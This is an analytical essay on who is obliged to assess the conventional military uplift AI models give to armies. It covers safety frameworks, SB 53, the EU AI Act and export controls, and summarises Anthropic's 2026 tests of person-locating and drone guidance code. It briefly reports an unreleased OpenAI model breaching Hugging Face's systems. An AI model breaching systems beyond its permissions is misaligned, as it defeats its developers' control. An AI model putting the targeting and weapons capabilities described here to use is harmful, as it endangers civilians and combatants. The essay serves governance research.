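# Who must assess the conventional military uplift that AI models give to states

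## What military uplift is and who could be obliged to assess it

Conventional military uplift is the extra ability an armed force gains in ordinary military work, such as finding targets, steering weapons or planning operations, when it uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most of these models are general-purpose ones, which companies train to write text and computer code for any customer. The rules that might apply are the policies AI developers publish on their models' dangerous capabilities and government export controls on weapons and civilian technology with military uses. Developers wrote their policies mainly to address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while governments wrote export controls to keep technology from adversaries. Conventional uplift to a state may therefore be covered by neither, in which case nobody has to measure it or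 act on it.

An AI model could provide military uplift by writing working guidance software for a one-way attack drone, a small aircraft that carries its explosive into the target. According to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the operator of a current Ukrainian drone of this kind locks the target, and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres, where jamming or speed can defeat a human pilot. The software has to find the chosen vehicle in the camera image, track it, estimate where it is going and turn that estimate into steering commands many times a second. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reports that its stronger models can write such code in simulation.

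The same code could add a great deal to one army and almost nothing to another. The army using the model might belong to an adversary of the developer's home country, an ally, a third state with no part in the rivalry, or the home country itself. Something close to the last case has already come up. In early 2026 Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon competition, offering Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm while leaving targeting and weapons decisions to people. It did not win, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, which cites Bloomberg.

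### Capability and uplift

A test can establish that the model can write the software, which is a fact about its capability. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the means it would otherwise have, so assessing it also requires knowing what the actor could do without the model. If the adversary employs several hundred guidance engineers and the third state employs three, the model may save the adversary some months on a product it would have had anyway, and give the third state a weapon it could not have built. The test score is the same in both cases. Anthropic writes of its own targeting and weapons tests that "we do not measure uplift directly". It thinks the results suggest that models would give new expertise to groups with few resources and amplify the capabilities of states short of analysts or engineers, many of which will still lack materials.

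Researchers who study chemical and biological risks try to measure uplift with trials. Some participants get the AI tool, a control group typically gets basic internet access, and both attempt the same task. Even in these trials the right baseline is hard to simulate, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, and members of the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. An army's baseline is harder to simulate because its alternatives to the model include trained staff, secret manuals, foreign suppliers and other AI models. Outside researchers also can't put an army in a control group.

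The baseline against which uplift is measured also changes. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a drone-piloting test, the company's partner Andon wrote the comparison programs with coding agents, because human-only baselines increasingly fail to reflect how engineers write software. The adversary's army can likewise download a competent model for free, and any one company's product then provides uplift only to the extent that it outperforms the free model. Every developer could truthfully report a small uplift even if the army's total gain from AI was large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the related complaint that many of the danger levels developers set for their models refer to increased human capability without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI help.

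There is little agreement on what "uplift" means. That paper contrasts a definition from RAND, a US research organisation, which covers any gain in human performance from access to AI, with the usage of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, which ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), uplift is how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. The choice matters for the four armies because, if uplift means harm by bad actors, an ally's drone programme cannot receive any, and a political question is settled before any assessment. The neutral definition, more ability with the model than without it, leaves that question open.

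### What conventional military work consists of

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which it calls a kill chain. *Winning the Kill Chain Competition* (Penney, 2023) explains the steps. Finding means noticing a possible target in surveillance data. Fixing means locating it and confirming that it is what it seems to be. Sensors then track it, and if they lose it, the crew has to return to an earlier step. At the target step, commanders match a weapon to the object, check the attack against the law of war and their rules of engagement, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Engaging means striking the target, and assessing means examining the damage and deciding whether to strike again.

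The drone software belongs to the engage step, though it also does some tracking. A general-purpose model could help at other steps in the chain by sorting messages, comparing photographs or drafting options for a commander. A gain at one step may help little if another step is the bottleneck. For example, an army with perfect guidance but no means of finding vehicles will hit few of them. This is another reason why a score on a single task is a poor measure of military strength.

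Assessing conventional military uplift differs from assessing uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Treaties forbid chemical and biological weapons to nearly every state, and a single use of the worst of them could kill thousands. An evaluator can look for a barrier, such as making the agent, and test whether the model helps someone overcome it. By contrast, any state may own attack drones. Better guidance improves them by degrees, often for people who already have the expertise, and the deaths are spread over many strikes. Civilian firms also need the same know-how. A firm that films cyclists from the air, for example, needs software that follows a moving object by camera. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, treats this as a problem of distinguishability, meaning how easily other states can tell civilian from military use. A model trained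 to assist in medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage, and a customer-service model could analyse intelligence.

### Safety frameworks and export controls

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Developers built these frameworks to prevent catastrophes, above all mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. A capability threshold is the level at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework whose critical CBRN threshold concerns an expert developing a novel threat or a low-skilled actor delivering a known one, which does not cover an army improving its drones. The same framework's cyber threshold mentions a "well-resourced and expert actor", which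 would fit a state, so it excludes conventional military uplift because of the kind of harm, not the kind of user. Developers also have usage policies, which set out what customers may do. These can forbid weapons work outright without obliging anyone to measure what the model contributes to it.

Governments built export controls to keep weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, away from states they regard as dangerous. Exporting states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members intend to cooperate to prevent military acquisitions by a state whose behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". They set it up because older international regimes had concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, so governments have faced a similar gap before. In the United States,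 the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and their technical data. How export controls treat the drone software depends largely on who receives it. They are meant to stop sales to an adversary's army, while an ally can expect easier terms and a domestic sale to the developer's own army is not an export.

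### The duty to assess and the duty to act

A duty to assess is an obligation to find out what military uplift a model gives, while a duty to act is an obligation to restrict, report or refuse once somebody knows about that uplift. Either duty can exist without the other. A company could test its model's guidance software thoroughly and publish the results without being obliged to do anything more, and a government could bar all service to a named army without ever measuring how much the service helped it.

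The two duties may also belong to different people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) cite the view of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying a risk, and that public deliberation and elected representatives should determine how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now set the acceptable level themselves. Under Starr's division, the developer would assess the drone software and a legislature or ministry would decide what follows.

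Either duty can rest on a statute, such as a law that requires tests before release; on a licence, if an export authority examines the buyer and attaches conditions to the sale; or on a contract, if a defence ministry buys the model on terms that oblige the seller to test it for the task or to stop certain uses. A public commitment, such as a safety framework, is a weaker basis because the company that made it can usually rewrite it. Without any of these, a company may still choose to run tests or close accounts, but it can stop when it likes.

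Four kinds of recipient and two duties give eight places in which an obligation may or may not exist:

| Whose army uses the model | Who must assess the uplift, and on what basis | Who must act on it, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary's | | |
| An ally's | | |
| An uninvolved third state's | | |
| The developer's own state's | | |

Who belongs in each row depends on where the developer is based. China's army, for example, is in the top row for an American company and the bottom row for a Chinese one.

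### The charge that CBRN crowded out the rest

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) was the first full statement of the problem. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West were researchers at the AI Now Institute, a US research body, and Meredith Whittaker was at the messaging service Signal. They argue that attention to hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons has "occluded" the military uses already under way, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which make up roughly the first half of the kill chain. The AI Now Institute, in its own summary, calls the CBRN concerns "not most pressing".

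Their main evidence of harm comes from Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza and that they link to a heavy civilian death toll. They concede that none of these is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind at issue here, and present them as a precedent. For foundation models, they could point in 2024 mostly to proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that pictures from OpenAI's image generator might help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, so the harm was still a prediction. Their argument about the rules is stronger. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a threshold based on computing power exempts smaller models regardless of how an army uses them.

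The paper's most distinctive argument is about personal data. Developers train commercial models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers. This information is also useful for intelligence work because it shows who people are and what they do. Attackers can extract training data by querying a model, without having its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the known methods for removing data from a trained model are unreliable. An adversary could therefore use a commercial product to get data about another country's citizens, even if governments limit computing power or the release of weights. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that states may have to keep personal data out of commercial models and keep military systems separate from those models.

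Later evidence suggests that removing personal data from training would address only part of the danger. When Anthropic asked models to work out where people lived from their old social media posts, it found no sign that the models had memorised the dataset. The models inferred the locations from what people had written. An intelligence service could still use models to make such inferences from its own data, even if developers removed every personal record from training.

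*Mind the Gap* treats states both as adversaries that might exploit commercial models and as users, chiefly the United States and Israel, that might kill civilians through error or expose their own forces to attack through insecure software. The concern about users is that the systems work badly, which is nearly the opposite of a concern about uplift. An unreliable targeting system can still kill many people, but finding it requires testing for errors, and a measurement of added strength could miss it. The paper shows that a subject is neglected more clearly than it shows that a duty is missing, because none of its five closing considerations would oblige anyone to measure how much a model adds to an army.

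The neglect continues. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out, in keeping with its research focus. That is a legitimate choice for a research report, and Anthropic's weapons tests that year show that at least one developer has begun to examine military applications.

### Whether a stronger lawful army is a harm

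One could accept every fact so far and still deny that anything is missing. States have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text bars it from interfering with their right to acquire legitimate means of defending themselves. An ally that uses better drones to stop an invading column has done nothing wrong, and neither has the company whose model helped write the code. More accurate weapons may also spare bystanders. A developer that withheld such help until it had weighed the military consequences would be conducting foreign policy without a mandate. On this view, the cells for allies and for the developer's own state should be empty.

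This argument is persuasive for a lawful army fighting a lawful war. It fails for an adversary, where export controls rest on the opposite judgement, and for a third state it depends on what that state does next. Governments themselves have not assumed that arms for recognised states are always harmless. In 1998 the Wassenaar members approved a non-binding paper on how to judge whether an accumulation of conventional weapons is potentially destabilising. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprints it among its best-practice documents as an aid to decisions on transfers. Hickey adds that states that cannot tell a rival's civilian use of a model from its military use may misread it and escalate, even if nobody has bad intent.

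The objection is also a stronger argument against a duty to act than against a duty to assess, because someone has to assess a particular transfer to find that it is harmless. A defender of the objection can reply that governments already make this judgment when they choose their allies, and that measuring uplift would change nothing. That reply holds only where a government has considered the transfer, and it may have no occasion to do so when an army downloads a model or takes out an ordinary subscription.

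## What developers' safety frameworks and the laws behind them cover

Developers test their models before any army can use them, so their safety frameworks are the earliest place to require an assessment of military uplift. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models. METR lists the risks that each company covers, and none of the lists includes conventional weapons. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half include AI systems that automate or speed up AI research.

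Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, mentions weapons development in one of its thresholds. The table of risks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions the military only as a possible victim of hackers. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI reflect the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Framework | Risks | Assumed user of the model | Nearest wording to conventional weapons or state armies |
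|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | Known agents: people with "basic technical backgrounds". Novel agents: "a well-resourced team". Automated research: users "including those backed by top-tier states" | "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself" |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Known agents: "novice" actors, with terror attacks by "non-state actors" as the feared result. Novel agents: "an expert" | "hacking military or industrial systems" |
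| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (from METR) | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | CBRN: "low to medium resourced actors" | None in METR's list of risks |
| Meta (from METR) | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | From "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to "a group with extensive resources" | None in METR's list of risks |
| xAI (from METR) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Malicious users | None in METR's list of risks |

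### The one threshold that mentions weapons development

Anthropic's threshold for automated research could in principle apply to conventional weapons, but writing drone software would fall far short of it. The model would have to automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in a field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. A model that did most of the work of a national missile laboratory might qualify, but one that helped a third state's three guidance engineers finish a product would not, even though those engineers may gain more from it than the laboratory would.

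The missile laboratory would not trigger the threshold as Anthropic applies it, either. The company writes that, for now, "our evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D", meaning research and development on AI itself. It will consider the threshold met if its models can replace all its own research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. No result in weapons research could satisfy either condition. Anthropic explains that current models are probably well suited to AI research, that AI research is easier to assess than other fields, and that automating it could quickly lead to the other dangers. These are good reasons to begin with AI research, but weaker reasons to test nothing else under the framework, given that Anthropic was able to test targeting and weapon guidance outside it in 2026.

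Even if a model crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's current policy would still not require the company to measure what an army gained from it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, explains that the policy separates recommendations to the whole industry from what Anthropic commits to do regardless of its competitors. The industry recommendation for automated research is that developers should make a strong argument that no user, including one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's own plans at that threshold are to do security research, log its internal AI work, check the model's behaviour, try to break its own safeguards, and publish reports.

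Developers can choose to cover uplift to states in their frameworks. In March 2025, Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The text that METR quotes gives "novel weapons design" and the acceleration of existing processes as examples. The drone engineers would get similar help, but the threshold excludes them only because their weapons are conventional. The July 2026 version has no threshold of this kind. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Its policy refers to governments as users mainly in connection with the risk that misaligned models might one day sabotage a government that relies on them.

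Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, has to review major contracts "for consistency with this policy", and this might include defence contracts. But the policy sets no condition on conventional weapons work, so a contract to supply an army would pass the review unless it involved one of the dangers the policy lists.

### How a risk gets into a framework

OpenAI is the most explicit about its criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", with tests for every covered release, if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria can be tried on the drone software, both when the adversary with hundreds of guidance engineers has it and when the third state with only three does.

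A risk is plausible only if there is a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. Conventional military uplift has one, in which the model writes the code, a larger share of drones hit their targets, and more people die. This pathway depends on decisions by a government and its officers, but OpenAI's pathway for biological weapons also depends on someone deciding to release them.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. No single attack drone does that, but the definition doesn't require the deaths to come from one incident. Suppose an army launches 5,000 drones a month and better guidance raises the share that hit from 30% to 50%. At one death or grave injury per hit, the 1,000 extra hits a month would add up to 3,000 deaths or grave injuries in three months. These numbers are invented but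 not excessive for a large war. The definition also doesn't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, or between lawful and unlawful wars. A company that regards help to a defending ally as harmless would have to add that distinction itself.

OpenAI's standard for measurability is that an evaluation should "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Its biological evaluations cover stages of making and releasing an agent, such as acquisition and formulation, and it treats the results as evidence about a danger that nobody can test directly. A simulator's score for guidance code is likewise indirect evidence, since the number of people the code eventually kills also depends on the army's sensors, factories and crews. It is hard to see why OpenAI would accept indirect evidence in biology but reject a simulated drone flight.

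A risk is net new if the outcome was not possible with the tools of about 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". By this test, the risk from the adversary, which already had guided weapons, is not net new, but the risk from the third state may be. A company that tests a model before release doesn't know which kind of army will use it, so it would have to choose a reference army, much as OpenAI chose a reference novice for biology.

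The fixed date solves the problem of moving baselines, since a comparison with 2021 counts the whole gain from AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. It also commits to acknowledging significant absolute risks even where its own models add little to what competitors' models already offer. Either approach would suit conventional uplift better than a comparison with a free model released last month.

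Conventional uplift falls furthest short of OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm meets the requirement if people feel it as soon as the outcome occurs, or if it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Better guidance for an army's drones takes effect over months, during which the other side can jam the drones, build shelters or obtain similar software. A contagious pathogen leaves much less room to adjust. The requirement would exclude very little if every death counted as irremediable harm, because every lethal risk would then meet it.

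OpenAI can therefore defend leaving conventional uplift out of its tracked categories. Leaving it out of the "Research Categories" is harder to justify, since these are for capabilities that fail the tests for tracking but still have "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm". Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. For a research category, OpenAI undertakes to develop its account of how harm could occur, work on ways to measure the capability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Adding conventional weapons would give OpenAI a modest duty to assess the uplift without a duty to act on it, which would answer the objection that a lawful army's gain is no reason to restrict anything.

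The other developers' rules for which risks to cover make it no easier to include conventional uplift. Meta's rule is stricter in one respect, because it depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a general-purpose model with several close competitors rarely enables anything uniquely. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. These could include a path through an army's drones, but the company decides which paths are the main ones.

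### Whether a developer has to add a missing risk

None of these developers has promised to add a risk just because an outsider can show that it meets the criteria. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. If it finds a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to monitor the capability. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked categories, on the grounds that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

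Anthropic has committed itself to slightly more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess and cover at least the ones in its policy. A reader could use these criteria to ask why the threshold includes weapons development but the evaluations don't, though Anthropic would not have to change the evaluations. Anthropic also takes catastrophic risk to mean something on the order of an existential threat or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Better drones for one army would seldom be that serious.

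OpenAI's criteria may soon change, as the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September. Both events involve cyberattack and control of the model, which are already among OpenAI's concerns, so they create little pressure to add conventional weapons.

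### State laws in the US

A statute could specify which risks companies must cover. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines which risks the framework must cover.

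According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

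The drone software seldom meets the numerical condition, because each strike usually kills far fewer than 50 people. A bombardment that officers planned with a model's help could easily meet it. Each case would also have to fall under a clause on the list. The clause on murder comes closest to covering the drone, which flies its last few hundred metres without a pilot. But a much smaller program does the steering, and the frontier model only wrote the code weeks earlier at an engineer's request. Even if a frontier model did select and attack targets by itself, killing enemy soldiers in combat is not generally murder, so prosecutors would first have to show that the attack broke the laws of war.

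A developer that never tested for conventional military uplift would therefore not breach SB 53. The statute also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. This exception currently makes no difference to ordinary conventional uplift, which is outside the definition anyway, but it would matter if California added conventional weapons to the list. Lawful uses by the US armed forces would stay exempt, while uses by any foreign army, allied or adversary, would be covered. A separate exclusion for information publicly available in similar form elsewhere would then exempt much of the help a model gives with ordinary tracking code.

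SB 53 does hold developers to the commitments in their frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that companies must be publicly accountable for those commitments "or face monetary penalties". A developer would therefore have to carry out conventional weapons tests if its SB 53 framework promised them, but it would face no penalty under the law for leaving them out. The law's whistleblower protections are similarly limited to reports of violations of the law and of serious dangers from catastrophic risk, so an employee who reported that a model was improving a foreign army's drones would probably need protection from another law.

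*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". SB 53 does not require even transparency about conventional uplift, because a company has to describe only how it handles the risks in the law's definition.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with these laws, which weakens the legal position of anything that appears only in their main frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. Its published compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyberattack, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. The reference to weapons development is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, so failing to follow up on it would probably not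 breach the framework that California enforces.

OpenAI has divided its documents in the same way. OpenAI (2026), which announces the compliance document, calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of the company's approach. The compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines systemic risk broadly, to include any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident. A bombardment planned with a model would fit that wording, but OpenAI then limits the document to cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

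OpenAI included harmful manipulation in a document written to satisfy regulators, a year after removing the closely related risk of persuasion from its own framework. The EU's code for AI developers names manipulation as a risk. A law that named conventional military uplift would probably get it added to the list in the same way. Getting it tested would be harder. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit the problem better than evaluation before it.

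New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 covered critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Under either version, a developer could leave conventional uplift untested, because an engineer asking a model for guidance code counts as meaningful human intervention. Illinois' SB 315 would require developers to test for conventional uplift only if its definition of the harms to assess included those from conventional weapons.

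### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk more broadly than the US state laws do. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice explains how they can comply. METR (2025), a sample framework modelled on the code, lists four main risks (cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and requires the developer to identify any other systemic risks.

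This duty to look for further risks is the strongest basis in any of these laws for assessing conventional uplift, and it could lead to real tests. According to the passage of the code quoted by METR, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer that identified help with drone guidance as a systemic risk would have to define levels of that help and determine which level its model had reached.

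Whether a developer must identify military uplift as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act depends partly on whose army gains. If an army hostile to the EU could strike European cities more effectively, the effect on public security would be clear. Helping an army fighting on another continent might lead to as many deaths without counting as a systemic risk, because the Act requires a significant impact on the EU market. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could argue that cheaper models write adequate tracking code. If the army belongs to an EU member state, the Act leaves national security to that state.

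A signatory that never tested for conventional uplift would therefore still comply with the code if it had gone through the identification process and given a defensible reason for excluding the risk. It would be in breach if it had assessed the four named risks without looking for others. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have a statutory duty to assess systemic risks and must show another way of meeting it.

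OpenAI's experience suggests that the open-ended duty may add little in practice. Its Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of its approach under the EU code. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies, the US government and the European Commission. The process identified the same four risks that the code names. OpenAI doesn't mention any others that it considered and rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered conventional weapons.

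Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that companies or governments put on the market, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a model sold to the general public stays within the Act even if an army is one of the customers. The exclusion also refers only to systems, while the duty to assess systemic risk applies to the general-purpose model, which the Act treats as a component of a system.

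If a company sells a model to the public and a defence ministry uses it to build a targeting tool solely for military use, the company still has duties under the Act for the model, but the Act does not cover the tool. The Act would cover the tool if the ministry later used it for civilian policing. A model that the company built for the ministry and supplied to nobody else would probably be excluded too, although this is open to some argument because the exclusion refers to systems, not models.

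The exclusion therefore exempts the ministry from assessing uplift, although the ministry can observe it most easily. It knows how its officers found targets before they had the tool and how they find them now. The company that made the model has only its test scores and a guess about the army's alternatives, but it is the one that may have a duty under the Act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, which could make the developer's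 existing promises more credible. But it could check a conventional weapons test only if the developer had already adopted one, and a company that ignored the accord would not break any law. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. That person could ask the companies to assess military uplift, but the companies could decline.

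## Anthropic's 2026 tests of targeting and weapons engineering

None of these policies and laws clearly required a developer to measure what its models could do for an army, but Anthropic measured some of this anyway. On 10 September 2026 its Frontier Red Team, an in-house research group, published the results of six evaluations. Three covered intelligence targeting, which means identifying and locating people, and three covered flight software for drones. The team tested four Anthropic models (Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview) and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer. It also ran GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, on at least one of the targeting tests.

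### Finding people from what they post

Finding a target and fixing its location used to take many hours of skilled work. Anthropic argues that the need for this work protects most people more than secrecy does, because the data that would expose them is often free online, cheap to buy or already in an intelligence service's files. Anthropic's targeting tests measure how well a model does the analyst's part of the job.

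In the first test, the model read invented social media posts from four platforms. It had to link the accounts that belonged to the same person and then sort the people into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. The test had 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The score combined the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers it found. Mythos Preview did best at both linking and sorting. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts in the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the posts contained more noise and the people hid their identities better. It matched Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at sorting people.

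Because a model wrote the posts, they contain repetitive and unnatural phrasing, and Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as a forecast of how they would perform on real data. The two invented settings were protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, so the task is closer to watching civilians for a security service than to finding enemy units for an army. Speed would matter in either case. A typical sample had about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read, and Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

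The other two tests measured how closely a model could locate someone. One used 6,000 Flickr photographs and gave the models no search tools or location data. The other used a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, drawn from a public 2010 dataset, and allowed limited web searches. Anthropic treated the centre of the small area from which each user had sent most of their posts as that user's home.

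| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Anthropic compared the models' results on photographs with those of people playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, and Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. The comparison is loose because the players had the easier task of locating a scene they could look around and move within, and because they saw only streets, while the Flickr pictures varied much more. An intelligence analyst would also have reverse image search,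 maps and colleagues, so the scores of top players working without tools are a poor measure of what an army could already do.

Median error also makes the open-weight model look weaker than it is. For finding a person, a photograph's location is much more useful when it is correct to within a kilometre than to within 400 km. Kimi K3 was accurate to within a kilometre for 16.7% of the photographs, almost as often as Opus 5, although its median error was twice as large.

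The posts revealed less. Always guessing New York would have produced a median error of 727 km, so the models clearly extracted a lot from a week of messages. GLM 5.2 did about as well as Sonnet 5. But an error of 20 km is only precise enough to identify a metropolitan area. At least one model placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributes 23 of these to luck, which leaves about one user in fifteen. Most of them had mentioned a place such as a dormitory, venue or street, while 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, local events and sports teams. The real risk may be higher, because Anthropic blocked searches that quoted a user's posts and suspects that models with unrestricted search would do better.

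A strike on a person requires knowing their current position, and neither test measured whether a model could find it. Anthropic leaves for future research the task of locating someone in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield.

### Writing flight software for drones

The weapons tests are closer to what an army's engineers do. In each test, the model received a written brief and a simulated small quadcopter, with wind and imperfect sensors. It wrote the flight software and revised it between flights, using a record of how each flight had gone. It had 12 flights, or 15 in the payload test.

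The guidance test covers the last few hundred metres of an attack on a vehicle that an operator has already marked. Its nine settings differ in how the vehicle moves, how visible it is and what surrounds it. In the payload test, the drone has to find a target and drop three weights on it. A flight succeeds if their median miss distance is within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

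| Simulated task (share of flights that succeeded) | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance: parked, conspicuous car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Guidance: car at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Guidance: low-contrast car | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guidance: all nine settings, 540 launches | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
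| Payload: stationary bullseye | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Payload: target moving at 3 m/s | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Payload: camouflaged car zigzagging among obstacles | 44% | 53% | 30% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Payload: weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Opus 5's 80% figure, the one most likely to be repeated, comes from the easiest of the nine guidance settings, which produced nearly half of the model's hits. Kimi K3 scored about nine hits in 540 launches, all or nearly all of them against the parked car. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

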